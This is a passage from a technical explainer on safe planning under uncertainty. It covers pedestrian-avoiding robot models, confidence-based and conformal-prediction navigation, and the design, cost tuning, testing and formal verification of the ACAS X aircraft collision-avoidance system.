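The number of states grows quickly because each state is a combination of several details. On the 8×8 grid, the person has 64 possible cells and 8 directions, the robot has 64 cells and 4 directions, each of the seven objects is either present or gone, and it is one player's turn or the other's. This gives about 34 million combinations, of which about 16 million can occur. If each cell is a stride long, the grid covers a patch of pavement less than five metres across. A second pedestrian would multiply the number of states by roughly 500.

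| Grid | Obstacles, litter, waypoints | States in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 2, 2, 3 | 16 million |
| 11×11 | 2, 2, 3 | 74 million |
| 11×11 | 4, 4, 4 | 2.7 billion |
| 16×16 | 2, 2, 7 | 3.1 billion |

A compressed representation let the software build any of these games within 30 seconds. Finding a good policy took up to 80 minutes on the 8×8 grids and 70 hours on the smaller 11×11 game, on a server with 48 processor cores. Only the uncompressed version of the software could output the policy, and it took up to 200 hours to build the smaller 11×11 game. Junges and colleagues therefore obtained policies only for the 8×8 grids and that one 11×11 grid. Each policy applies to one fixed layout, so moving a bin creates a new problem to solve.

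Stopping early saves a lot of time. In a simplified 11×11 model that resolves ties in the robot's favour, Junges and colleagues needed about 500 rounds and four hours to finish, but the first 100 rounds took 40 minutes and gave an almost identical policy. They report no bound on how much lower the early policy's probability of success could be.

### Modelled people and real ones

Junges and colleagues report several faults in their pedestrian model. On a 20×20 grid, which a person could cross in about 20 steps, most simulated walks took more than 30. The simulated pedestrians wander in wavy lines because the scores reward reaching a waypoint and don't penalise walking in circles. The scores also don't account for the edge of the grid, so pedestrians have a substantial chance of walking off it. Some entries in the tables are outliers that produce odd behaviour in particular layouts. The model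 has no memory, so it can't represent someone who has already begun to step aside.

The robot's probabilities hold for these people. The direction of the error isn't obvious, because a wandering pedestrian is harder to avoid than one who walks straight, but one who has left the grid may not be an obstacle at all.

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors with the robot work, gives some measure of the gap. In the study, 25 students walked through a virtual room with a path, targets to collect and obstacles to avoid. The researchers fitted a model of the same family to three of each student's walks, then used it to predict the direction of each step in the fourth. The predictions were off by 18 degrees on average when the student only had to follow the path, and by 27 or 28 degrees when there were also targets or obstacles.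 An older method that didn't split the walk into separate tasks was off by more than 50 degrees.

An error of 27 degrees is respectable for a model of human walking. On the sidewalk grid, though, the smallest turn is 45 degrees, so the error is more than half of the smallest turn. A robot that meets a stranger also has none of that person's earlier walks to learn from. Zhang and colleagues note that Rothkopf and Ballard demonstrated the original method on a simulated avatar, not on people.

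### A robot that notices when its predictions fail

No model of a person is always right, so a robot can check its predictions as it goes. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use the same softmax with a coefficient β in place of 1/τ. They treat β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person. After each observed movement, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for about ten values of β. A movement the model had given a low probability shifts belief towards low β, which spreads the predictions out. Older observations gradually lose weight.

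Suppose the robot considers τ = 0.075 and τ = 0.5 equally likely, and the person then turns right. Under the sidewalk scores, a right turn had a probability of 0.7% at the lower temperature and 21% at the higher one, so the probability of the lower temperature falls from 50% to 3% after a single step. If the person were in the same position again, the robot would predict a 21% chance of a right turn, up from 11%.

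The robot in the experiments, a small quadcopter, looked for an efficient route with a collision risk below 1%, which amounts to picking a point on the Pareto curve by capping risk. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one set of walks, people went around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. The adaptive robot generally kept further away from them than robots with a fixed high or low β, and arrived sooner. When people headed for a destination missing from the robot's list, the distances were similar and the adaptive robot was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, adapting made little difference.

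The 1% figure doesn't limit the collision risk over a whole route. The robot can't compute that risk in real time, so it uses the highest probability at any single moment. If a route has ten moments with a 1% risk each, the true risk is between 1% and 10%, but the planner uses 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and argue that constant replanning makes up for it, since the robot can change course as the estimated risk rises. As with replanning under a discount, this works only while the robot can still get out of the way, and the robot flew at up to 0.25 metres per second while people walked at about 1 metre per second. They also assume that the person doesn't react to the robot, which is always true when the person's movement is a replayed recording.

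### Guarantees from past prediction errors

More recent work tries to guarantee safety without a model of how people choose their steps. It uses conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. For example, researchers might test a program that predicts pedestrians' paths on 99 recorded walks and note its largest error in each walk. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors is a margin that will cover a new walk with a probability of at least 95%, whichever program they use. A robot that stays that much further from the predicted path is safe with the same probability.

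The margin is valid only if the new walk comes from the same source as the recorded ones. But people respond to robots, so pedestrians may move differently if the robot uses the margin to plan a bolder route. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) addresses this by changing the robot's plan in small stages. The method starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, perhaps two metres, runs the plan repeatedly and measures the errors. Before each change to the plan, it enlarges the measured margin by the most that the change could shift a pedestrian's path. Each plan then has a guaranteed probability of staying safe for the whole run, except for a small chance that the measurements were unrepresentative.

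The bound on the shift assumes that a small change in the robot's behaviour causes at most a proportionally small change in the pedestrian's. A pedestrian who keeps walking until the robot comes within a metre and then jumps back violates this assumption. The method also needs a lot of data. For a failure rate of 5%, with 99% confidence in the measurements, the formula requires at least 922 runs before every change of plan. For a failure rate of 0.1%, it requires about 2.3 million.

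*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the margin while the robot is moving. The margin grows if people stray outside it too often and shrinks otherwise. A planner proposes a route, and a separate check compares it with the margins. If the route fails, the robot checks a list of stops, slow movements and braking turns. If none of those passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

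Their theorem limits the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to someone:

share of steps too close ≤ δ + r + share of steps with an exception

The operator chooses the target δ. The exceptions are steps in which the robot failed to track a nearby person or had no certified action. The term r shrinks only logarithmically with the number of steps. With the tuning constant in its formula set to 1, r is 0.27 after 400 steps, which is about 40 seconds at ten camera updates a second, and still 0.11 after a million. A smaller constant reduces r, but it also makes the margin jump to infinity sooner. No route can then pass the check, so the step counts as an exception.

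Even when r is zero, the theorem limits the fraction of steps, not the fraction of trips, in which the robot gets too close. If δ is 1%, the robot may be too close for 4 steps out of 400, and those 4 steps could all be part of one collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues regard such time-averaged guarantees as undesirable, which is a reasonable objection for a robot among pedestrians.

CoCoNav performed better in tests than its theorem guarantees. Guo and colleagues simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people in a ten-metre square, with 10 runs in each of nine settings, and CoCoNav had a collision in 2 of the 90 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be about 0.3% to 8%. A separate comparison under one of the same conditions found a collision rate of 20%, compared with 10% in the main test. A competing planner with wider margins also had few collisions, but it took more than 100 seconds for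 a crossing that CoCoNav made in 39, and it ran out of time in most runs. The tests counted a run as a success if the robot reached the goal in time, even if it hit someone, so CoCoNav had a success rate of 100% and a collision rate of 10% with eight pedestrians moving in random directions. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot among real people, but they did not report a collision rate.

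## ACAS X: an aircraft collision-avoidance policy computed by dynamic programming

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a policy that engineers computed from an MDP. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Unlike the sidewalk robot, it has moved beyond simulation, and regulators in the US and Europe now permit it in airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded the work, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre, did much of the design. The system acts in the last minute before a possible collision, when airspace rules and air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Its designers meant it to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners worldwide must carry.

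### The rules in TCAS

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steps. TCAS first extends both flight paths as straight lines at constant speed to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If the time and distance are both small, it warns the crew. A traffic alert helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the threat is more serious, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to make a specific vertical manoeuvre.

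To choose the advisory, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. It chooses the direction that gives the larger vertical separation, then projects every advisory in that direction and issues the weakest one that gives enough separation. In Katz and colleagues' example, the aircraft must pass at least 400 feet apart and the better direction is down. Limiting or stopping the climb would not give enough separation. Descending at either 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS tells the pilot to descend at 1,500, the weaker of the two.

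Many other rules cover noisy sensors, several intruders, and when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. These rules interact, so small changes take a long time. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the last revision, Version 7.1, took nearly six years although it changed only a few things.

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a midair collision about 8-fold if one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both do and both crews follow its advisories. But TCAS also issues many unnecessary alerts. More than 80% of the advisories that Lincoln Laboratory recorded in US terminal areas came during normal, safe flying. About half involved aircraft that were legally passing 500 feet above or below each other. TCAS has no information about pilots' intentions, so it can fail to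 distinguish an aircraft that is about to level off from one that is about to climb into another.

### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were on converging paths over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, which instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the freighter's crew to descend. A controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed his instruction while the freighter's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

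The advisories would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that TCAS could still have prevented it by detecting that the Tupolev was descending and telling the freighter to climb instead. The TCAS rules at the time didn't allow that reversal. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, but a system that plans for one predicted future can handle only the deviations its designers anticipated.

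The danger was already apparent in 2001, when the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 near Shizuoka, Japan, also followed a controller instead of TCAS and missed another of the airline's jets by a few metres. The two aircraft had 677 people on board, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. Part of the remedy is procedural. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once its crew reports that it is responding to an advisory.

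### The encounter as an MDP

ACAS X assigns probabilities to possible flight paths instead of predicting a single path. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes in detail an early version with five state variables.

| Variable | Range in the 2011 model | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 feet | 21 |
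| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | 21 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft are too close horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds | 41 |
| Current advisory and the pilot's response to it | – | 23 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 8.7 million states. One number, the time left, replaces all the horizontal positions and speeds. A single table with the full geometry would have taken more than a terabyte. A separate small table gives the probability that the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally after each number of seconds from 1 to 40. The system combines the two tables in flight, and together they take about 500 megabytes. The problem can be split this way because a climb or descent hardly changes the horizontal paths.

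The actions are the advisories and issuing no advisory. While a pilot is not following an advisory, the model gives the aircraft a random vertical acceleration each second, drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. In the simplest version, the pilot always responds after five seconds. A later version gives the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding in each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but about a third of pilots take longer and about one in seven takes more than ten seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer introduced this change in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* because a policy computed for a fixed delay can become less safe when pilots respond after a different delay.

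The costs determine which policy is optimal. A near midair collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs are actual collisions.

| Event | Cost in the 2011 model |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
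| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos call these values somewhat arbitrary. With them, an advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point. Knox and colleagues made the same kind of break-even calculation for crash penalties in automated driving, except that the alternative to acting there is to stay parked, while here it is to fly on.

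### Working backwards from the collision

Dynamic programming fills in the table backward from the moment of closest approach. At that moment, a state has cost 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. For states with one second left, the program applies the Bellman equation once, with costs in place of rewards and no discount. This gives J(s, a), the expected cost of taking action a in state s and the best actions after that. The program stores these costs and uses them to compute the costs for states with two seconds left, and so on.

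In a toy version of the problem, relative altitude comes in blocks, and an NMAC occurs if the two aircraft are in the same block at time zero. Without an advisory, the relative altitude stays the same with probability 0.4 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.3 each. An advisory moves the aircraft one block in the chosen direction with probability 0.8, and zero or two blocks with probability 0.1 each. Each second of an advisory adds 0.01 to the cost. The table gives the expected cost of no advisory and of the best advisory, with the lower one in bold.

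| Seconds left | Same altitude: silent / advisory | One block apart: silent / advisory | Two blocks apart: silent / advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 / **0.110** | 0.300 / **0.010** | **0** / 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.050 / **0.029** | 0.037 / **0.011** | **0.003** / 0.010 |
| 3 | **0.0182** / 0.0220 | 0.0140 / **0.0135** | **0.0045** / 0.0103 |

With one second left and both aircraft at the same altitude, silence leads to an NMAC with probability 0.4. An advisory has a cost of 0.01 and fails with probability 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.11. With three seconds left, the expected cost of silence is 0.4 · 0.029 + 0.6 · 0.011 = 0.0182, where 0.029 and 0.011 are the bold numbers from the row above.

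The real calculation took less than a minute on one processor core in 2011, far less time than the sidewalk game of Junges and colleagues took. The ACAS X model is smaller, and because its clock only counts down, the program can stop after 40 rounds without checking whether the values have settled.

### Why the best policy sometimes stays silent

In the last row of the toy table, the best policy issues an advisory when the aircraft are one block apart but waits when they are at the same altitude, even though that position is more dangerous. At the same altitude, choosing a direction now would be a guess, and there is a 60% chance that the aircraft will drift apart within a second, which would make the safe direction clear. One block apart, the safe direction is already clear, so waiting gains less.

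The full policy also waits. In a plot of the best action against relative altitude and time, the region where ACAS X issues an advisory has a notch at equal altitude, well before the closest approach. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay. Waiting reduces unnecessary advisories and reversals, but it relies on the probabilities being about right.

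The 2011 policy also gives no advice in the last five seconds. If the pilot always needs five seconds to respond, an advisory that late can't change the outcome but still incurs a penalty of 0.01, so silence is optimal even when a collision is certain. Silence wouldn't be optimal if an advisory had even a 2% chance of producing a manoeuvre in time, and with random pilot delays the policy can issue advisories in the last seconds. Few pilots would accept silence before a collision because of an assumed five-second delay, so the random delay is the better model.

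A similar gap came from ending the model too early. The first version stopped as soon as the aircraft were within 500 feet horizontally, so an advisory at that point had no benefit in the model. But two aircraft flying almost parallel can stay that close for many seconds. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos added five more steps at the end, and the policy then issued advisories at that range too.

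Sometimes the best advice is to climb towards an aircraft above. If one's own aircraft is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, it may not have time to stop the climb and pass below, in which case climbing through the other aircraft's altitude is safer.

The assumed pilot behaviour can also change the policy. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared two models of a descending pilot who receives a new instruction. In the first, the pilot ignores all instructions until responding to the new one. In the second, the pilot follows the old instruction until then. In the situation they plotted, with both aircraft starting level, the policy never strengthens a descent under the first model, because there is a 75% chance that the pilot will stop descending for a second. Under the second model, it strengthens the descent in some states.

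### Using the table in flight

The aircraft's sensors are noisy, so the system has a belief, a probability for each of several possible states. That makes the problem a POMDP. Computing the optimal policy for a POMDP of this size is infeasible, and ACAS X uses an approximation called QMDP. It looks up the cost of every action in each possible state, averages the costs using the belief, and picks the action with the lowest average:

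π(b) = arg min over a of Σ b(s) · J(s, a)

Suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that the aircraft will pass safely and a 40% chance that they are on a collision course. If they will pass safely, staying silent has a cost of 0 and advising a descent has a cost of 0.01. If they are on a collision course, the costs are 0.30 and 0.05. A system that relied on the most likely state would stay silent. QMDP weights the costs by the probability of each state, which gives 0.12 for silence and 0.026 for the descent advisory, so it issues the advisory.

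QMDP assumes that the exact state will be known one second later. It therefore assigns no value to improving the sensors' view, and it can perform poorly when actions that do so matter. This weakness is probably small here, because a climb or descent likely adds little to what the sensors already measure every second. Still, dynamic programming proves the table optimal only for an aircraft with perfect sensors.

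The belief also includes whether the pilot is responding to the advisory. After telling a pilot to climb, the system compares the aircraft's vertical speed with what it would expect from a pilot who is responding and from one who isn't, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. TCAS needs special rules for this. Disobedience by the other crew, the problem at Überlingen, affects the other aircraft's altitude and vertical speed. Both are in the state, so the table includes the cost of reversing the advisory.

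Some requirements are hard to put into the MDP, so ACAS X handles them with online costs, which it adds in flight to the costs in the table. One of these discourages descents near the ground. Limits on advisories at low altitude mattered in the 2025 collision over Washington.

Another online cost coordinates two equipped aircraft. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft's system adds a large cost to every climb. Vertical manoeuvres are simple to coordinate because one aircraft should go up and the other down. Turns are harder because two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, but when one overtakes the other they should turn in opposite directions. The best choice is less clear when their paths cross, so ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, has a separate table for these messages,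 computed from another MDP.

When there are several intruders, the system looks up the costs for each one separately and picks the action whose worst cost is lowest. Suppose one intruder is above and one below. Climbing has a cost of 0.30 against the upper aircraft and 0.02 against the lower, descending has costs of 0.02 and 0.25, and levelling off has costs of 0.08 and 0.09. The system levels off, because the worst cost of that action is only 0.09. Looking up each intruder separately avoids adding variables to the table for every extra aircraft, but nobody has proved that the combined choice is optimal.

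### Fifteen months of adjusting the costs

Holland and colleagues describe how the team set the costs for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. The team computed a table, tested it, listed what they disliked, changed the costs and computed another, going through nine rounds in 15 months. They tested safety on millions of simulated encounters. To measure the number of alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory near 21 busy US terminal areas. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

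The first table reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, which is effectively a hand-written rule against it. Early tables also issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind that require a climb or descent. The team raised the general penalty for alerts and added one that grows with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later tables issued more advisories to level off, which many pilots were about to do anyway.

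The same optimisation produced all nine tables, and each was optimal for its own objective, including the one that reversed ten times in 21 seconds. The objective improved over the 15 months, and people had to judge whether it was good enough.

The penalty for an alert also determines how many near collisions occur under the policy. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed tables that guard against the worst of three levels of random acceleration, much as robust value iteration does for an interval MDP, and tested them on a million simulated close encounters.

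| System | Cost of an alert | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 1,130 | 92.9% |
| Optimised table | 0.01 | 30 | 96.3% |
| Optimised table | 0.10 | 290 | 83.1% |

Raising the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.10 removes about 13,000 alerts per 100,000 encounters and adds about 260 near mid-air collisions (NMACs), or one NMAC for every 51 alerts avoided. That rate is consistent with the penalties, since one NMAC is weighted the same as 100 alerts in the first table and 10 in the second. Both tables produce fewer NMACs than TCAS, but the optimisation can't determine which table is better.

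The cost of an alert is set by negotiation. Katz and colleagues name the FAA, the European air traffic research programme, manufacturers and pilots' associations among the parties whose views count. They also mention methods that infer the preferred balance between alerts and collision risk from people's choices. Giving alerts a cost is reasonable on safety grounds, because pilots who receive too many may stop trusting them, and an unnecessary climb can bring an aircraft close to a third one. But the MDP includes neither effect, so the cost of an alert has to stand in for both.

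Designers can also set penalties by working backwards from the results they want. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) fixed the penalty for an NMAC and let a search program vary the penalties for alerts, reversals and ending an alert. The targets, based on ACAS Xu, were an NMAC in about 0.1% of encounters, an alert in 19% and a reversal in 0.3%. Because the search chooses penalties to produce these rates, the penalty for a reversal is a poor measure of how bad a reversal is.

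### Near collisions prevented and caused

Midair collisions between airliners are too rare to show whether ACAS X is better than TCAS, so the evidence comes from simulation. Katz and colleagues put the recent rate at about one per 650 million flight hours. Jets now fly about 75 million hours a year, which works out to one collision about every nine years.

The simulated aircraft come from encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft fly near each other. Lincoln Laboratory built its main model from nine months of US radar data. One probabilistic network generates the starting positions and speeds, and accounts for correlations such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Another generates the changes from second to second. The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.05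 means that the system reduces the probability of an NMAC by 95%.

| Test | TCAS | Optimised policy | Times fewer NMACs | Alerts compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, head-on encounters from the policy's own model | 169 in a million | 3 in a million | 56 | 31% fewer |
| 2011, encounter model from radar data | 1.13% | 0.09% | 13 | about the same |
| 2012, tuned ACAS X | risk ratio 0.0896 | risk ratio 0.0480 | 1.9 | 40% fewer |
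| 2013, after nine rounds of tuning | risk ratio 0.0360 | risk ratio 0.0148 | 2.4 | 59% fewer |

The advantage is largest in encounters drawn from the model that produced the policy. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they designed those encounters to stress the logic, not to estimate its performance in real airspace. The later tests used noisy sensors, and by then the cost function also accounted for what pilots and controllers would accept, so the smaller advantage of 1.9 to 2.4 is the more useful estimate. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the risk ratio for TCAS itself differs by a factor of 2.5 between 2012 and 2013.

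Holland and colleagues split the 2013 ratio into near collisions that the system failed to prevent and near collisions that it caused. For every 1,000 NMACs that would happen with no system, TCAS failed to prevent about 19 and caused about 16. ACAS X failed to prevent about 7 and caused about 8, so more than half of the remaining risk under the optimised policy comes from its own advisories. Some of this induced risk is unavoidable, because a system acting on uncertain information sometimes gives an instruction that leads to a near collision when the aircraft would have passed safely without it.

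These figures are based on an assumed standard pilot response. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an article that argues for better traffic displays, cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly to resolution advisories. If that is typical, both systems provide less benefit in practice than the table shows. The random delays in the MDP should make ACAS X less sensitive to late responses, but it can't help if the crew ignores its advisories.

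In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the MDP didn't include such approaches. The designers responded with ACAS Xo, a variant that uses a separate table for a neighbouring aircraft that the pilot selects. In the 2013 tests, ACAS Xa strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS, because it starts with the mildest advisory that should work.

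The available manoeuvres limit how safe an optimal policy can be. In a head-on encounter, for example, slowing down only delays the collision. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) computed an optimal policy that could only tell an aircraft to speed up, slow down or hold its speed change. In one large set of encounters, its risk ratio was 6 to 69 times those of the policies that use climbs and turns. It missed the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk-ratio targets of 0.18 against an aircraft without a collision-avoidance system and 0.04 against an aircraft with one.

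### Flight tests, standards and use

During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major rounds of flight tests. These flights couldn't measure the risk of a near collision, because the pilots kept a safe distance and 279 encounters were far too few. The tests did let the team check the simulator against real aircraft, and they revealed performance problems and pilot complaints about the alerts. In a later operational evaluation, airline-type crews flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. The team then changed the logic for traffic alerts and adjusted the software that tracks other aircraft. Other researchers have checked the policy with mathematical proofs and automated stress tests.

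Approval starts with a technical standard, which the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE develop with regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers. The FAA then issues an order on how to build equipment to the standard. The TCAS standard contains the system's rules as pseudocode. The ACAS X standard contains program code that reads from the table, so manufacturers have much less logic to write and can install an update by loading a new table.

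| Variant | Intended for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners, in place of TCAS | RTCA standard DO-385A and FAA order C219; permitted in the US and Europe |
| ACAS Xo | Selected aircraft, for example on parallel approaches | Covered by the same FAA order as Xa |
| ACAS Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | RTCA standard published |
| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | RTCA standard published |
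| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | In development |

ACAS X is permitted but not yet widely used. The rules still require TCAS, and early in 2026 FlightGlobal described a US bill that would press the FAA to plan for wide adoption of ACAS X. AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives' bill has provisions on both Xa and Xr. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that US lawmakers reached an agreement on 17 November 2026 about receivers that show pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Congress still has to approve it. In work on uncrewed aircraft, the company Reliable Robotics has finished FAA-contracted flight tests of a system built around ACAS X near a Californian airport. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the data went to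 the RTCA committees that write the standards.

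## Formal checks of the ACAS X policy

The ACAS X table minimises expected cost, so it can select an advisory with some risk of a near midair collision (NMAC) if every other advisory has a higher expected cost. Real aircraft also move continuously, while the model represents motion in one-second steps and the system interpolates between grid points. An optimal table can therefore contain advisories that are unsafe in flight.

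Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking to compute the probability of several undesirable events in an MDP based on the ACAS X design. Their results include errors from dividing continuous motion into steps, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. Jeannin and colleagues started from the equations of motion instead. For each advisory, they derived a set of intruder positions and proved that a pilot who follows the advisory when the intruder is in one of these positions can't have a near mid-air collision. They then compared the positions with the ACAS X table.

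### The slowest climb a pilot may fly

A hybrid system is a model that combines sudden changes, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. Here three differential equations describe the motion:

r′ = −u
h′ = −v
v′ = a

The variable r is the horizontal distance to the intruder, and u is the speed at which that distance shrinks. The variable h is the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft, and v is the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft relative to the intruder. The pilot chooses the acceleration a. Primes mark rates of change. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

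Suppose the advisory is to climb at a speed of V or more. A pilot who complies either climbs at V already or accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The slowest permitted climb gains this much height in t seconds:

- v·t + (g/8)·t², until the speed reaches V
- V·t − (V − v)²/(g/2), after that

A pilot who complies stays on or above this path. An NMAC is therefore impossible if the intruder is always more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path. The positions that meet this condition make up the advisory's safe region.

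For example, if two level aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the slowest permitted climb takes 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the aircraft close at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe only if the intruder is at least about 4,900 feet away.

Pilots also need time to react, and the proof has to cover whatever they do during that delay. Jeannin and colleagues allow any vertical acceleration up to a limit, including acceleration in the wrong direction. In the same example, the result depends heavily on that limit.

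| Pilot's behaviour before complying | Time needed before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally |
|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 seconds |
| Flies level for 5 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Accelerates downwards at g/6 for 5 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Accelerates downwards at g/2 for 5 seconds | 44.7 seconds |

ACAS X typically issues advisories 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, so under the harshest assumption this advisory would fail the test throughout that range.

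### The proof in KeYmaera X

Jeannin and colleagues wrote their proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The statements have the form

P → [α] Q

which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of the program α. P places the intruder in the safe region of the current advisory. In each round of α, ACAS X keeps its advisory or switches to any other that passes the safe-region test. The pilot then picks any acceleration that the advisory permits, and the aircraft move according to the equations. Q is the absence of an NMAC. The main step is to show that an intruder in the safe region stays in it while the pilot complies, so the result holds for any number of rounds.

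The definition of the safe region sets a condition for every future moment, which is convenient in a proof but slow to check billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote a second version as a list of plain inequalities and proved the two equivalent. KeYmaera X passes the arithmetic to the commercial program Mathematica, so the proofs also depend on Mathematica being correct.

The proofs cover aircraft that don't meet exactly head-on, provided both fly straight. If the aircraft would pass 300 feet apart horizontally, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with the 500-foot radius reduced to √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet.

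### Billions of counterexamples

In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the safe regions with Run 12 of the table, a development version from July 2014. They checked 4,461,600 head-on states in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory, and assumed that pilots respond at once. The table's choice failed the test in 44,306 states, or about 1%. In 11,524 of them the intruder was too close for any advisory to help, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have passed.

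The 2016 comparison used Run 13, which stores scores for 648 billion states. The computation took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each. For the test described so far, Jeannin and colleagues used only the 196 billion states with no previous advisory. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's choice failed and another advisory would have passed. They found 14.8 to 15.5 billion counterexamples, depending on the assumed pilot, or nearly 8% of those states.

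In one of them, the intruder is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at 1,980 feet per minute. The horizontal distance closes at 200 feet per second, so the aircraft are closest after 20 seconds. If neither changes course, the pilot's aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft climbs only about 70 more feet while the intruder descends 500, and the two pass about 30 feet apart vertically. Following the advisory causes the NMAC unless ACAS X changes it in time.

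In many of the counterexamples, ACAS X avoided the near mid-air collision (NMAC) when the whole system ran in simulation, because it issued a stronger advisory later. Its designers told Jeannin and colleagues that the test was too strict. To avoid disturbing pilots, ACAS X is designed to give few or only mild instructions early in an encounter, and it relies on being able to correct them later.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker property. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe, or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test this, they compute the lowest and the highest path that a complying pilot could fly until a second advisory takes effect. The advisory passes if the strongest instruction in the same direction is safe from the lowest path, or a reversal is safe from the highest. (For an advisory to descend, the two swap places.)

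They ran this test on all 648 billion states for 16 kinds of pilot. The table gives the number of counterexamples in millions. Each column heading shows when the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories.

| Strongest acceleration before complying | 0 s, 1 s | 1 s, 2 s | 3 s, 5 s | 5 s, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 266 | 100 | 39 | 32 |
| g/6 | 310 | 117 | 101 | 165 |
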